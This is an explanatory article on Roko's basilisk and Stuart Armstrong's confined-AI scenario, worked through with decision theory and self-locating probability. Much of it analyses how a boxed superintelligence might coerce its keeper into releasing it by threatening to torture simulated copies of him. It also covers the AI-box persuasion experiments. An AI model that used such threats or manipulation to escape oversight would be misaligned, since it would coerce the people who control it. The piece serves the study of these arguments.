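# Roko's basilisk and other simulated-torture scenarios in AI risk

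## What the scenarios claim and the ideas they rest on

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. It is the best known of a small group of arguments in which an advanced AI tortures simulated copies of people, or threatens to. A simulated copy is a computer model of a person that the scenarios assume is detailed enough to think and feel as that person does, though nobody knows how to make one. The AI in these arguments is a superintelligence, meaning it is far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

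Two scenarios account for most of the discussion. In one, people keep a superintelligence on an isolated computer, where it can only calculate and exchange text with a human keeper. To get out, it tells the keeper that it is running many conscious copies of him, that it will torture them unless he releases it, and that he may be one of them himself. The researcher Stuart Armstrong devised this threat. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander retells it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with a million copies. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* describes a trillion simulated people and adds a promise of endless euphoria for those who release the AI.

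In the other scenario, Roko's, a future AI that is benevolent in most respects punishes those who knew it might come and did too little to bring it about. If the threat works at all, it works because people today can reason out what such an AI would do, without any message sent back in time. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before.

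Both scenarios circulated among people who worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. "The existential-risk community" is a loose name for several groups. It included LessWrong and the closely connected Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, took up AI as one of its causes. The name also covers academics who study these risks and safety researchers inside AI companies. The groups share some members and much of their vocabulary, but what forum users thought in 2010 is weak evidence of what a safety researcher at an AI company thinks now.

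### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Roko draws on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, to argue that a machine that does not exist yet can influence people now. The confined AI scenario does not need this argument, because the AI is already running and can talk to its victim.

The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it this way. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the player would leave box A behind. She made her prediction and left before the player chooses. The puzzle is whether the player should take both boxes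 or only box B.

Under causal decision theory, the player chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing the player does now can fill or empty box B. If *p* is the probability that the million is already there, taking box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the causal decision theorist takes both. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left box B empty, so the player typically gets $1,000.

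Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that would be the best news about the world if you learned you had done it. Learning that you had taken only box B would mean it was 99% likely to be full, so that choice has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Learning that you had taken both would mean box B had only a 1% chance of being full, for an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes only box B.

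Followers of logical decision theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) consider every place where the same decision procedure runs, as well as the causal effects of the act. They too take only box B, but for a different reason. The predictor has an accurate model of the player, so the player's decision procedure runs twice, once in the model and once in the player's head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two runs to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. The player therefore asks which output would be best if both runs produced it.

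Evidential and logical decision theories differ on a second puzzle. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An evidential decision theorist, in the standard version of the theory, refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A follower of functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's choices and so does not depend on the smoker's decision. Likewise, in Roko's basilisk, a logical theory links a distant AI to your decision only to the extent that one of you has an accurate model of the other, so a mere correlation is not enough.

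The prisoner's dilemma brings in a second player. LessWrong's account of Roko's argument uses these payoffs in dollars, with yours first:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| You defect | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

You get more by defecting whatever the other player does: $15 instead of $10 if they cooperate, and $1 instead of nothing if they defect. Two players who both reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $10. If the other player is an exact copy of you, it will make the same move you do, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each. A causal decision theorist still defects, because her move does not cause her copy's move. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her copy will cooperate too. A follower of a logical decision theory cooperates because the same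 procedure determines both moves. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this version of the dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's place.

Philosophers have not agreed on which decision theory is correct. LessWrong describes causal decision theory as the most popular among working decision theorists. Critics object that its defenders leave Newcomb's game poorer, but the philosopher James Joyce argued in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person is not at fault for doing badly in a game rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the choice, however the player arrived at it. They are hardly neutral, since functional decision theory is their own proposal. Yudkowsky also invented timeless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory.

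Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate and act on their models of each other. It may be possible between strangers as well as copies. Slate Star Codex gives the example of two players in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can propose terms to the simulated opponent, see whether it accepts, and know that the real opponent is doing the same, so they settle on cooperation without communicating. Acausal blackmail is the hostile counterpart, a threat that is never sent and works only because the target models the threatener. Even friendly cooperation has demanding requirements. According to LessWrong, two players can count on cooperating through timeless decision theory only if both use it and both know that they do.

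### Whether a simulation could feel pain

Both scenarios threaten pain, and a computer model can be in pain only if it can have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, assumed that experience would arise if a computer reproduced the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron. This premise is fairly modest, since it doesn't require that any program that behaves like a human has a mind, and Bostrom called it widely accepted. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, go further and list as true that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, though they offer the whole list tentatively.

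John Searle is the best-known philosopher to reject the premise, and Bostrom and Shulman cite his 1980 paper among the views they oppose. Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating symbols. The answers might pass for a native speaker's, but the man doesn't understand them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. He also considered the case that matters here, a program that imitates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied that if the man instead operated water pipes and valves arranged like those neurons, neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

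If Searle is right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, both scenarios fail. A simulated person could not suffer, and a gatekeeper who feels anything could conclude that he is the original. Whether Searle is right remains an open question, so these threats can be no more credible to a person than the claim that Searle is wrong.

The size of the threats depends on further assumptions. A LessWrong wiki entry on confining AI mentions, among the "more speculative" ways an AI might escape, a threat to torture millions of conscious copies of its keeper for thousands of years. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that a run at double speed produces the same experience in half the time. On those assumptions, a fast enough computer could simulate a thousand years of suffering in an afternoon. But whether identical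 copies count separately is contested. In the Slate Star Codex post, an April Fools' Day speculation, Alexander raises the possibility that they share a single stream of consciousness, in which case a million copies might contain no more experience than one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* starts with a hundred identical copies of one simulated world and treats their moral status as a problem that philosophers have largely neglected.

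### Three reasons to care about a copy

If the copy does suffer, its suffering might influence the person it resembles for three distinct reasons, which are easy to confuse.

A threat to torture copies can frighten a person who does not care about copies if he might be one himself. In the Slate Star Codex version, the keeper first dismisses the threat because he does not care about copies of himself. The AI then tells him that it started the simulation five minutes ago and that every copy is hearing this same message. The keeper now faces self-locating uncertainty, which means he does not know which of several beings with the same experience he is. His fear is ordinary self-interest and requires no unusual view of personal identity. It does require that the copies already exist and that their experience at this moment matches his.

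A simulated copy of you may count as you. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation of their brain, much as someone survives a coma. On that view, a person who died decades before the AI existed would still have something to fear from it. Roko's scenario needs this to be true if it is to threaten people who die before the AI is built. Readers of the Slate Star Codex post disagreed about whether it is. One, a doctoral student in neuroscience, argued in effect that you identify with your future self because it will have your memories, and that you have about as much reason to identify with a simulation that has the same memories. Another replied that the AI could torture a billion simulations "and at no point will I feel a lick of pain".

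You may instead care about the copy as you would about anyone. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on silicon. They use the term "mind crime" for an AI creating conscious beings inside its own mind and abusing them. This kind of concern doesn't depend on the copy's likeness to you, so the AI could use a million simulated strangers as hostages just as effectively.

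Each of these reasons can fail on its own. A keeper who is sure that a copy would be a different person, and who doesn't care about strangers, still has to consider whether he is the copy.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, singletons and the word "basilisk"

Roko's AI is meant to be good. Its goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky offered this as an alternative to writing today's moral opinions into a very powerful machine. People disagree about values and change their views over time, so doing that might make today's mistakes permanent. Roko asked what an AI with this goal would do to people who had delayed its arrival. He called the AI a "singleton", which LessWrong defines as a superintelligent AI system. Bostrom uses the term more widely, for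 any single agency with the final say over the whole world. An AI in that position would have no rival or court to stop it from punishing whomever it liked.

An information hazard is a true or possibly true idea whose spread can cause harm. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are one example. On LessWrong, a "basilisk" is an information hazard that harms or endangers the people who hear it.

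The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. It entered science fiction through "BLIT", a short story that the British writer David Langford published in 1988. Langford recalls in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* that he started with mathematics. He had read Douglas Hofstadter's account of Gödel's theorem, in which a cleverly built statement brings down a system of mathematical proof from inside, and had also read about the failings of pattern-recognition software. He imagined an image that could bring down the brain in the same way. In the story, anyone who gets a good look at such an image dies, and terrorists stencil it on walls while wearing distorting goggles to protect themselves.

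The idea of a thought that the mind cannot survive predates Langford. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points to Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), in which a riddle puts people into a coma. But other novelists, including Greg Egan and Ken MacLeod, referred to Langford's version by name. In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a character scares off possible eavesdroppers by announcing that she is about to display a "Fractal Basilisk".

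Looking at Langford's image is enough to cause harm, so nobody has to carry out a threat. Roko's argument could harm its readers in the way he described only if a future AI existed, was able to hurt them, and chose to.

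## The confined AI that says it is simulating you

Stuart Armstrong published "The AI in a box boxes you" on LessWrong on 2 February 2010, five months before Roko's argument appeared there. The post is short and partly a joke, and it describes a threat that a confined AI makes to its keeper, Dave. Dave has spoken to the AI twice, once for three seconds about the weather and now for twenty seconds. He is about to leave for a nightclub when a last message appears on his terminal.

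The AI writes that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand years of experienced time. It will start every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that decide not to release it. Then it asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

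The AI in Scott Alexander's retelling says it made the copies five minutes ago, while Armstrong's AI says it will make them and backdate their experiences. One commenter concluded that he could not be a copy because the AI had not made any yet, but a copy would read the same promise and could reassure himself the same way.

Armstrong also asked readers to consider the case where they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. This rules out the easiest answer, that the AI is bluffing.

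### The odds of being the original

Suppose N copies and one original all have the same experience at this moment. If the keeper gives each of the N + 1 positions equal weight, his chance of being the original is 1/(N + 1), which is 1/2 with one copy and about one in a million with a million copies.

Suppose the keeper cares only about himself. He could ignore a threat to torture other people, but he may be one of the N copies under threat, and each copy the AI adds makes that more likely. Let T be how bad the torture would be for him, and C how bad the AI's escape would be for him. If he refuses, he suffers T with probability N/(N + 1). If he agrees, he suffers C with probability 1/(N + 1), because a copy who presses the release button releases nothing. Refusing is therefore better for him only if C is more than N times T. With a million copies, the AI's escape would have to be over a million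 times worse for him than a thousand years of torture.

The philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" had defended the equal weighting. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender, though Elga admitted to some discomfort with this conclusion. One of Armstrong's commenters objected that there are far more ants than humans, so by the same reasoning he should have expected to be an ant. The objection fails because Elga's principle covers only beings whose experience is the same, and an ant's experience is different from that of a person reading the AI's threat.

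This step requires exact copies, or at least copies whose experiences exactly match Dave's. If he knew of one difference between his last five minutes and theirs, he could rule out being any of them.

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the copies existing. In Armstrong's version, the AI makes them only if the original Dave refuses, so the figure applies in full only if he is going to refuse. A Dave who was sure that the original would give in could be sure that he was the original.

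Some people think Dave should skip the sum, regard himself as all the copies at once, and choose one answer for everybody. If they all refuse, the AI stays confined and the copies suffer, but if they all agree, an AI that has just threatened mass torture goes free. A commenter who saw the problem this way reduced it to whether you would accept torture to save the world. He added that if the copies count morally, they "also get a vote", and that copies who share Dave's values would vote to refuse.

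### What LessWrong readers replied

Yudkowsky answered that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and so would never find himself in one. His answer is about avoiding the threat altogether. Other commenters proposed switching the machine off before it could hurt anyone, which might work if the machine were slow. A million copies at a thousand years each come to a billion years of experience. To simulate that in the three seconds Dave might need to reach the switch, the AI would need enough power to run about ten quadrillion human brains at normal speed. The commenter who raised the question of speed thought that Dave should give in to a machine that could do this, and that whoever had given it so much power with such a weak safeguard had been very foolish.

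Wei Dai objected that even a quick reset could come too late. The AI could tell Dave that if he is the original, it has already simulated him, seen what he would do, and tortured or spared the copies accordingly. Someone replied that a reset would at least stop the AI from doing it again, which is a good reason to press the button but doesn't help the copies that have already suffered. Other commenters pointed out that the torture could also come later. The AI might escape by some other route and carry out the threat, or a different AI with the same goals might do it on its behalf.

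Yudkowsky conceded Wei Dai's point in an edit and explained that he had instead meant that an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows he will reset it, so it gains nothing by making the threat. A user called wedrifid made the same argument with thermite in place of the button. The AI can make exact copies of a keeper only if it knows him well enough to foresee his refusal. If it doesn't know him that well, he has much less reason to think he is a copy.

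The argument is good, but it protects only people who really would refuse, and only from an AI that has judged them correctly. An AI might still go ahead with its threat if it mistook a stubborn keeper for a weak one, or if it had committed in advance to punishing every refusal, whatever the keeper's policy. Yudkowsky wrote that the right answer was obviously to ignore blackmail while staying open to trades that benefit both sides, but that he did not know how to derive this answer because parts of the decision theory he needed had not been worked out.

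Several readers doubted that the AI could copy Dave. It has only a text terminal and twenty-three seconds of conversation, in which Dave might have typed about a hundred characters. According to Vice, a human brain has trillions of connections. One commenter compared the task to squeezing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. This objection is close to decisive against the scenario as Armstrong wrote it, unless the AI's builders had already given it a scan of Dave's brain or a great deal of information about him.

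The AI could get round this objection, but only by weakening its threat. Dave relies on memory to know how little he has typed, and the AI could have invented that memory along with the rest of his life. He might then be a fictional keeper who resembles nobody outside the simulation. But in that case he can no longer count N exact copies and one original. He has to guess how many people with made-up lives might be having a conversation like this, and there is no agreed way to estimate that number. Another commenter illustrated the problem by threatening to imagine the reader's whole life, and then the reader's torture, unless the reader handed over $100. Nobody would pay, because nobody believes that imagining someone in pain creates a being that feels it. The AI's threat is stronger than the commenter's only if Dave has reason to think the AI can create minds.

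A reply to Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could simulate people who are like him in most respects but would not press reset. The commenter saw that Yudkowsky would have little reason to fear being one of them, since he is ready to press the button. The AI would then be threatening only other people, and asking Yudkowsky whether he is inside the box would no longer put pressure on him.

### When the copies suffer whatever they answer

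One commenter proposed what he called a nastier version. If the keeper refuses, the AI will simulate several million thinking beings, each in a conversation like the keeper's, and torture them all whether they say yes or no. They need not resemble the keeper or even belong to the same species, so the AI doesn't need a scan of the keeper's brain.

The outsider is the person in the outside world. If you say no, you learn that the outsider said no, because either you are the outsider or you are a simulated being who exists only because the outsider refused. Either way, there are millions of simulated beings and one outsider, so you are almost certainly simulated and facing torture. If you say yes, the outsider may have said yes too, in which case the AI never ran the simulations, and you are the outsider and safe. The commenter concluded that an evidential decision theorist who wants to avoid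 torture should say yes, because that answer is better evidence that they are safe.

How strongly saying yes suggests that you are the outsider depends on how you assign probabilities. Suppose the outsider is equally likely to say yes or no, and a refusal leads to a million simulated beings, half of whom say yes. One method gives each of the two possible worlds a probability of one half and divides it equally among the people in that world. Someone who says yes then has a two-in-three chance of being the outsider, while someone who says no has about a one-in-500,000 chance. Another method gives more weight to worlds with more people. The chance is then about one in 500,000 whichever answer you give, so saying yes no longer suggests that you are the outsider. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends release only under the first method, and philosophers disagree about which method is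 right.

Causal decision theory gives a self-interested person no reason to release the AI. If you are simulated, the AI will torture you whatever you say, and if you are the outsider, it will not torture you at all. Your answer does not affect your own fate, so even a mild preference for keeping the AI confined is enough to justify refusing. An outsider who cares about other people has a harder choice, because refusing would cause the AI to create and torture millions of them.

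In Armstrong's own version, the AI tortures a copy because that copy refused, so a selfish causal decision theorist who thinks he is probably a copy has a reason to give in. The nastier version removes that reason because the simulated beings are doomed in advance.

### Earlier boxes and earlier threats

Armstrong took his setting from an argument about whether people could safely confine a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because it would persuade someone to release it. To show what even a human could do, he played the AI in text conversations with people who were sure they would never release it. At least two of them released it. LessWrong lists five of these AI-box experiments, in which the guard had to listen for at least two hours. It also lists 26 that Justin Corwin ran with no time limit, on people he had approached himself.

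Yudkowsky never published his transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether he used anything like Armstrong's threat. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes sceptics who could not see how he had won, including one who wondered why anyone would listen to the AI player "when there's $10 to be had". A LessWrong user who reviewed the results thought that Yudkowsky had done well when about $10 was at stake and failed when the stakes were much higher, and suspected that real fear makes guards harder to persuade. If so, threatening torture might be a poor way for an AI to get out of the box. But that is a guess from a handful of games, none of which put the guard in any danger.

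Rolf Nelson had already proposed, on a mailing list in 2007, that humans could use the threat of simulation to deter a rogue AI. He imagined two possible futures for 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI and all is well. In the other, a rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places.

Nelson's plan was to promise publicly, in advance, that if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs and observations. He would let the copy reach the point of destroying humanity, then shut it down before it could finish its calculation unless it relented. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it was not the copy, and might spare humanity to be safe.

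A LessWrong commenter worked out when the AI should take the promise seriously. Let P be its chance of finishing the calculation if it destroys the Earth, Q its chance if it doesn't, and R the probability that it is not in a simulation. Its chance of finishing is P × R if it ignores the promise, since a simulated AI that attacks gets nothing, and Q if it heeds the promise. If P is 99% and Q is 90%, the AI should spare the Earth if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that it is in a simulation. The promise works because a calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation, whereas simulated paperclips would not tempt an AI that wanted real ones. Armstrong's threat relies on the same feature, because simulated pain, if it is possible at all, is real pain.

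Armstrong's post refers to neither Nelson's proposal nor Elga's paper, though one commenter mentioned the proposal and another cited the paper. *Message to Any Future AI*, a later paper addressed to the AI itself, also uses Nelson's proposal. It tells the AI that it is probably in a simulation that tests how it treats humans.

Nelson thought his plan had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he listed ways it could fail. The rogue AI might have a policy of ignoring coercion, or people might not bother to keep the promise once they were safe. He also observed that simulation arguments never change what humans do, and that other powerful minds might be no different. He had already made this point about Elga, guessing that the philosopher would not really surrender if he were in Dr. Evil's place.

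## Roko's argument of July 2010, step by step

Roko's argument works only if the thought of a future machine changes what people do with their money.

Roko came to his argument through a practical problem. In a LessWrong post of 22 July 2010, "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", he argued that people who give heavily to charity suffer for it in their private lives. He reasoned that markets reward you for being useful to strangers, but charity doesn't. If you give away most of your income, you help billions of people a tiny amount each, and they ignore you. Your partner, children and friends each lose much more, and they can make your life harder in return.

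Roko thought that people who worked on existential risk had it worse, because their cause also seemed weird. He wrote that his own relationships with his family had suffered, and that the partner of someone "vitally important" in the movement had pressed that person to do less. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, the partners of some Singularity Institute donors had threatened to break up with them over the money they gave away. One reader answered that partners resent any time or money that goes elsewhere, whether or not it goes to charity, which may be true but leaves the donor with the same problem.

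### The gamble in the title

Roko proposed a way out the next day, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The trick relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky considers obviously true. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe, so if a quantum event decides your bet, you will win in some branch.

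RationalWiki illustrates the plan with a lottery ticket. The donor firmly commits to giving any winnings to AI research, then buys the ticket. In nearly every branch he loses the price of the ticket, and his partner has little reason to object, but in a few branches he wins and AI research receives a fortune. The plan also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, which do not reliably share human values. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

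The trick moves money into a few branches without creating any. A commenter in *Which random money schemes do you think would be best at this?* considers a similar bet, in which a quantum random number generator determines when to stake 25 bitcoins at odds of 10 to 1. He expects to end up with about 248 bitcoins in one universe out of ten, which averages 24.8 bitcoins per universe, slightly less than he staked. Roko's donor would likewise do no more for AI research, averaged over the branches, than if he had donated the price of the ticket.

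The ticket was also meant to protect the donor from punishment by a future AI. In most branches the AI would have received nothing from him, so to spare him it would have to credit him for winnings that existed only in other branches. It might do that if it judged people by their policies, but it would not if it judged them by what they had actually given.

### The premises

Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours. Copies survive on other websites, and LessWrong, RationalWiki and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* all quote from its central paragraph. In it, Roko wrote that a good superintelligence "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable income. To precommit is to bind yourself in advance to an act you might not want to perform later.

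Roko was writing for people who already knew the background. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) counts at least four premises that are nearly unique to the LessWrong community. For anyone else, the argument needs setting out in full:

1. People will one day build a good superintelligence, which will follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).
2. Every day of delay costs lives. More than 150,000 people die each day, and the AI could save many of them.
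3. The AI reasons acausally. When it chooses a policy, it takes into account how people who predicted that policy will have responded.
4. Some people today can model the AI well enough for its policy to influence them.
5. The AI therefore gains by having precommitted to punish those who knew about the danger and did not give all they could, because fear of punishment makes people give more.

Roko presented the first premise as a possibility, writing about what might happen "if a positive singularity does occur", meaning an intelligence explosion that turns out well for humanity. The threat requires only some chance that this will happen.

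The second premise comes from RationalWiki's paraphrase. In the paragraph LessWrong quotes, Roko instead said that more donations would raise the chance that a good AI arrives at all. For an AI that cares about future generations, even a slightly better chance of human survival could be worth far more than arriving a day sooner. Either benefit gives the AI a reason to want more donations.

A good AI would also need a reason to accept the harm of punishing people. Suppose that fear of punishment brought the AI into existence one day early, and the AI then had to punish a thousand people to carry out the threat. If it could prevent all of that day's deaths, it would have saved 150 lives for each person it punished. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, might approve, depending on how severe the punishment was. Roko called the punishment unjust but also "oh-so-very utilitarian".

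The word "precommitted" is puzzling because an AI cannot bind itself to anything before it exists, and once it exists, the donors have already given or kept their money. Roko therefore needs the third premise. An AI that follows a logical decision theory treats its policy as having already influenced the donors who predicted it, so it would act as if it had made the promise before they decided. Critics have mostly attacked this step, because punishing people after they have decided looks like a waste of resources.

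Roko anticipated another objection, that nobody would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He answered that someone at the Singularity Institute was already having nightmares about it. Nightmares are evidence of fear, but the AI gains only if frightened people donate more than they otherwise would have.

### Alice now and Bob later

LessWrong illustrates the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice is alive now, and Bob is a program that will run in the future. Alice knows Bob's exact source code, so she can see that he will check whether she left him a large sum of money. He will produce things she likes if she did, and things she dislikes if she did not.

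Suppose the sum is $1,000 and Alice would pay up to $10,000 to avoid what Bob will do if she leaves him nothing. She should leave the money if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Bob will run one day, since 10% of $10,000 is $1,000. If she does, Bob has influenced her before he exists and without sending her a message.

Bob can do this only if he follows the right decision theory. If he follows causal decision theory, he will see that he cannot change the choice Alice has already made, so he will not spend resources rewarding or punishing her. Alice can read this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob instead follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he recognises that Alice in effect has a copy of his program in her head. Her model of him therefore outputs the same decision he makes about what to do to people who leave him nothing, and she acts on that output.

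The situation resembles Newcomb's problem, with Alice as the predictor and Bob as the player. Alice leaves the money only if she predicts that Bob would punish her for keeping it, much as the predictor fills box B only if it predicts that the player will leave box A. Bob accepts the downside of being an agent who punishes, as the player accepts the loss of $1,000, because such agents get the money.

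In Roko's argument, the donor takes Alice's role, the AI takes Bob's, and the money is the donor's disposable income. The comparison is weakest where Alice reads Bob's code, because nobody has the source code of a superintelligence and a donor can only guess what it would do.

According to RationalWiki, Armstrong had already introduced acausal blackmail as a consequence of timeless decision theory in a March 2010 post, following a description that Yudkowsky gave at a Singularity Institute workshop. Roko applied the idea to an AI that was supposed to be good, and to the people paying for its development.

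### Why knowing the argument matters

An AI would gain nothing by punishing people who had never heard of existential risk, because nobody can respond to a threat they have never thought of. Roko therefore expected a future of "fun and plenty" for people ignoring the problem, though it might be "a living hell" for many of those trying to help.

Roko was not consistent about how many people the AI would punish. If it punished everyone who knew about the risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income, almost nobody who knew would escape. He had written the day before that he had never heard of anyone giving 99.5% to any charity. But he also suggested that the AI might punish only a fraction of those reducing existential risk, "say, the least generous half". Under that rule, a donor's safety would depend on what other donors gave, and each could try to give more than the rest.

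Knowing about existential risk is enough to put someone in danger under either rule. Roko claimed that knowing his argument increased the danger, because people who had thought about the AI's reasoning had a better chance of simulating its source code in their heads. In the two-agent version, they are closer to Alice's position.

Roko wrote that if you gave more to avoid punishment, the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish you". He seems to have meant that the AI has more reason to threaten people who respond to threats. Someone who gave everything would still be safe under the 100% rule, but someone who gave a little more out of fear might end up worse off.

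This is why the argument counts as a basilisk in LessWrong's sense. If its premises are true, explaining it to someone puts that person in more danger. A charity that warned the public about existential risk would also expose its audience to punishment, while people who refused to listen would stay safe.

### What Roko concluded

Roko concluded, in LessWrong's summary, that we should never build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian and optimises for humanity's extrapolated values. Many people have instead taken the argument as advice to help build the AI before it is too late. In the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer called Gilfoyle decides to work on a new AI for this reason.

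Roko argued that an AI built to follow CEV might punish the people who had tried to bring it about. Humans would find that appalling, so an AI meant to carry out humanity's deepest wishes would be acting against human values. He concluded that something must be wrong with CEV as a goal.

Roko made this explicit in the comments. Someone objected that threats like these would send a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates instead of raising money. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

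This conclusion makes more sense than obeying the threat. In 2010 nobody had built the AI, and the institute Roko was addressing could still change its plans. If donors believed his premises, they could insist on a different design, which would protect everyone. Giving away all their money would at best protect themselves, and it would help build the machine threatening them. Yudkowsky thought the probability that a friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it was about zero. He also said that if he had expected a particular design to do this, he would simply have built a different AI.

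RationalWiki reports that Roko wanted to replace CEV, but its introduction describes the basilisk as an argument for accepting or funding ideas about the singularity. LessWrong says that RationalWiki's editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's project. The mistake is understandable, because the central paragraph of Roko's post describes an AI that wants donations, and someone who read only that paragraph could easily think Roko wanted them too.

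### Torture, simulations and other additions

The passages of Roko's post that LessWrong and RationalWiki quote include the words "punish" and "living hell", but not "torture" or "simulation". "Torture" is a reasonable reading of "living hell", though it is more specific than the quoted text. LessWrong uses the word in its summary, and Yudkowsky used it when he later explained why the post had made him angry.

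In RationalWiki's paraphrase of the post, the AI might simulate people to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations for those actions to influence the original people. This suggests that simulated copies were part of Roko's scenario from the start, though a paraphrase by critics is weaker evidence than his own words. Roko did not use Armstrong's suggestion that you might already be the simulation, according to RationalWiki.

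In Roko's argument, the AI could punish a donor directly if it arrived while the donor was still alive, and would need a copy only if the donor had died.

Later versions of the threat were more elaborate. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces one from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the AI threatens to make "a perfect copy of your mind" and torture it for "billions of subjective years". Roko's quoted paragraph gives no length of time. Chivers's AI also demands that people work to create it as fast as possible, whereas Roko wrote about donations to reduce existential risk. Roko's AI might therefore spare someone who gave everything to prevent a deadly pandemic, while Chivers's might still punish them.

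Other writers changed the AI's character. Roko's AI has no grudge against the people it punishes, and would leave them alone if the threat could not bring in more donations. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compares the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is so great, and describes both as involving "a vengeful Almighty".

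Some retellings stay closer to Roko's original post. The description of Attitude Consultant's podcast episode *Roko's Basilisk Boogie* keeps the word "punish", the demand for 100% of disposable income, and the AI's benevolent goal.

### How a tiny probability can seem to matter

The argument can put pressure even on someone who thinks its premises are almost certainly false. Let *p* be the probability that the AI will exist and punish you if you keep your money, *L* the size of the punishment, and *C* the cost of giving everything away. If giving everything away eliminates the risk, someone who minimises expected loss should do so when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

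Suppose that giving everything away would be as bad for you as ten years of torment. The table gives the expected loss from keeping your money, for two lengths of punishment. The first row uses Roko's own estimate of the probability of harm, about 1 in 500, which he gave a few months after the post, when he also wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas.

| Probability of punishment | Expected loss if the punishment lasts 1,000 years | Expected loss if it lasts 1 billion years |
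|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2 years | 2 million years |
| 1 in 1 million | about 9 hours | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 30 seconds | 1 year |

With a punishment of a thousand years, the expected loss is below ten years even at Roko's probability, so you should keep your money. With a billion years, you should give everything away unless the probability is below 1 in 100 million. A sceptic who puts the probability at 1 in a billion can keep the money unless the punishment is longer than ten billion years, but nothing in the calculation limits its length. The calculation also leaves out any other AI that might punish people for giving. In 2020, Roko himself compared this omission to the standard objection to Pascal's wager.

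## Would such a threat be carried out, and should anyone give in?

An AI that tortured people for having kept their money would gain nothing by it. They would have made their decisions years before, the AI would already exist, and punishing them would use computing power that could go to its other goals. LessWrong readers raised this objection to Roko's post, and Yudkowsky later called it the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk.

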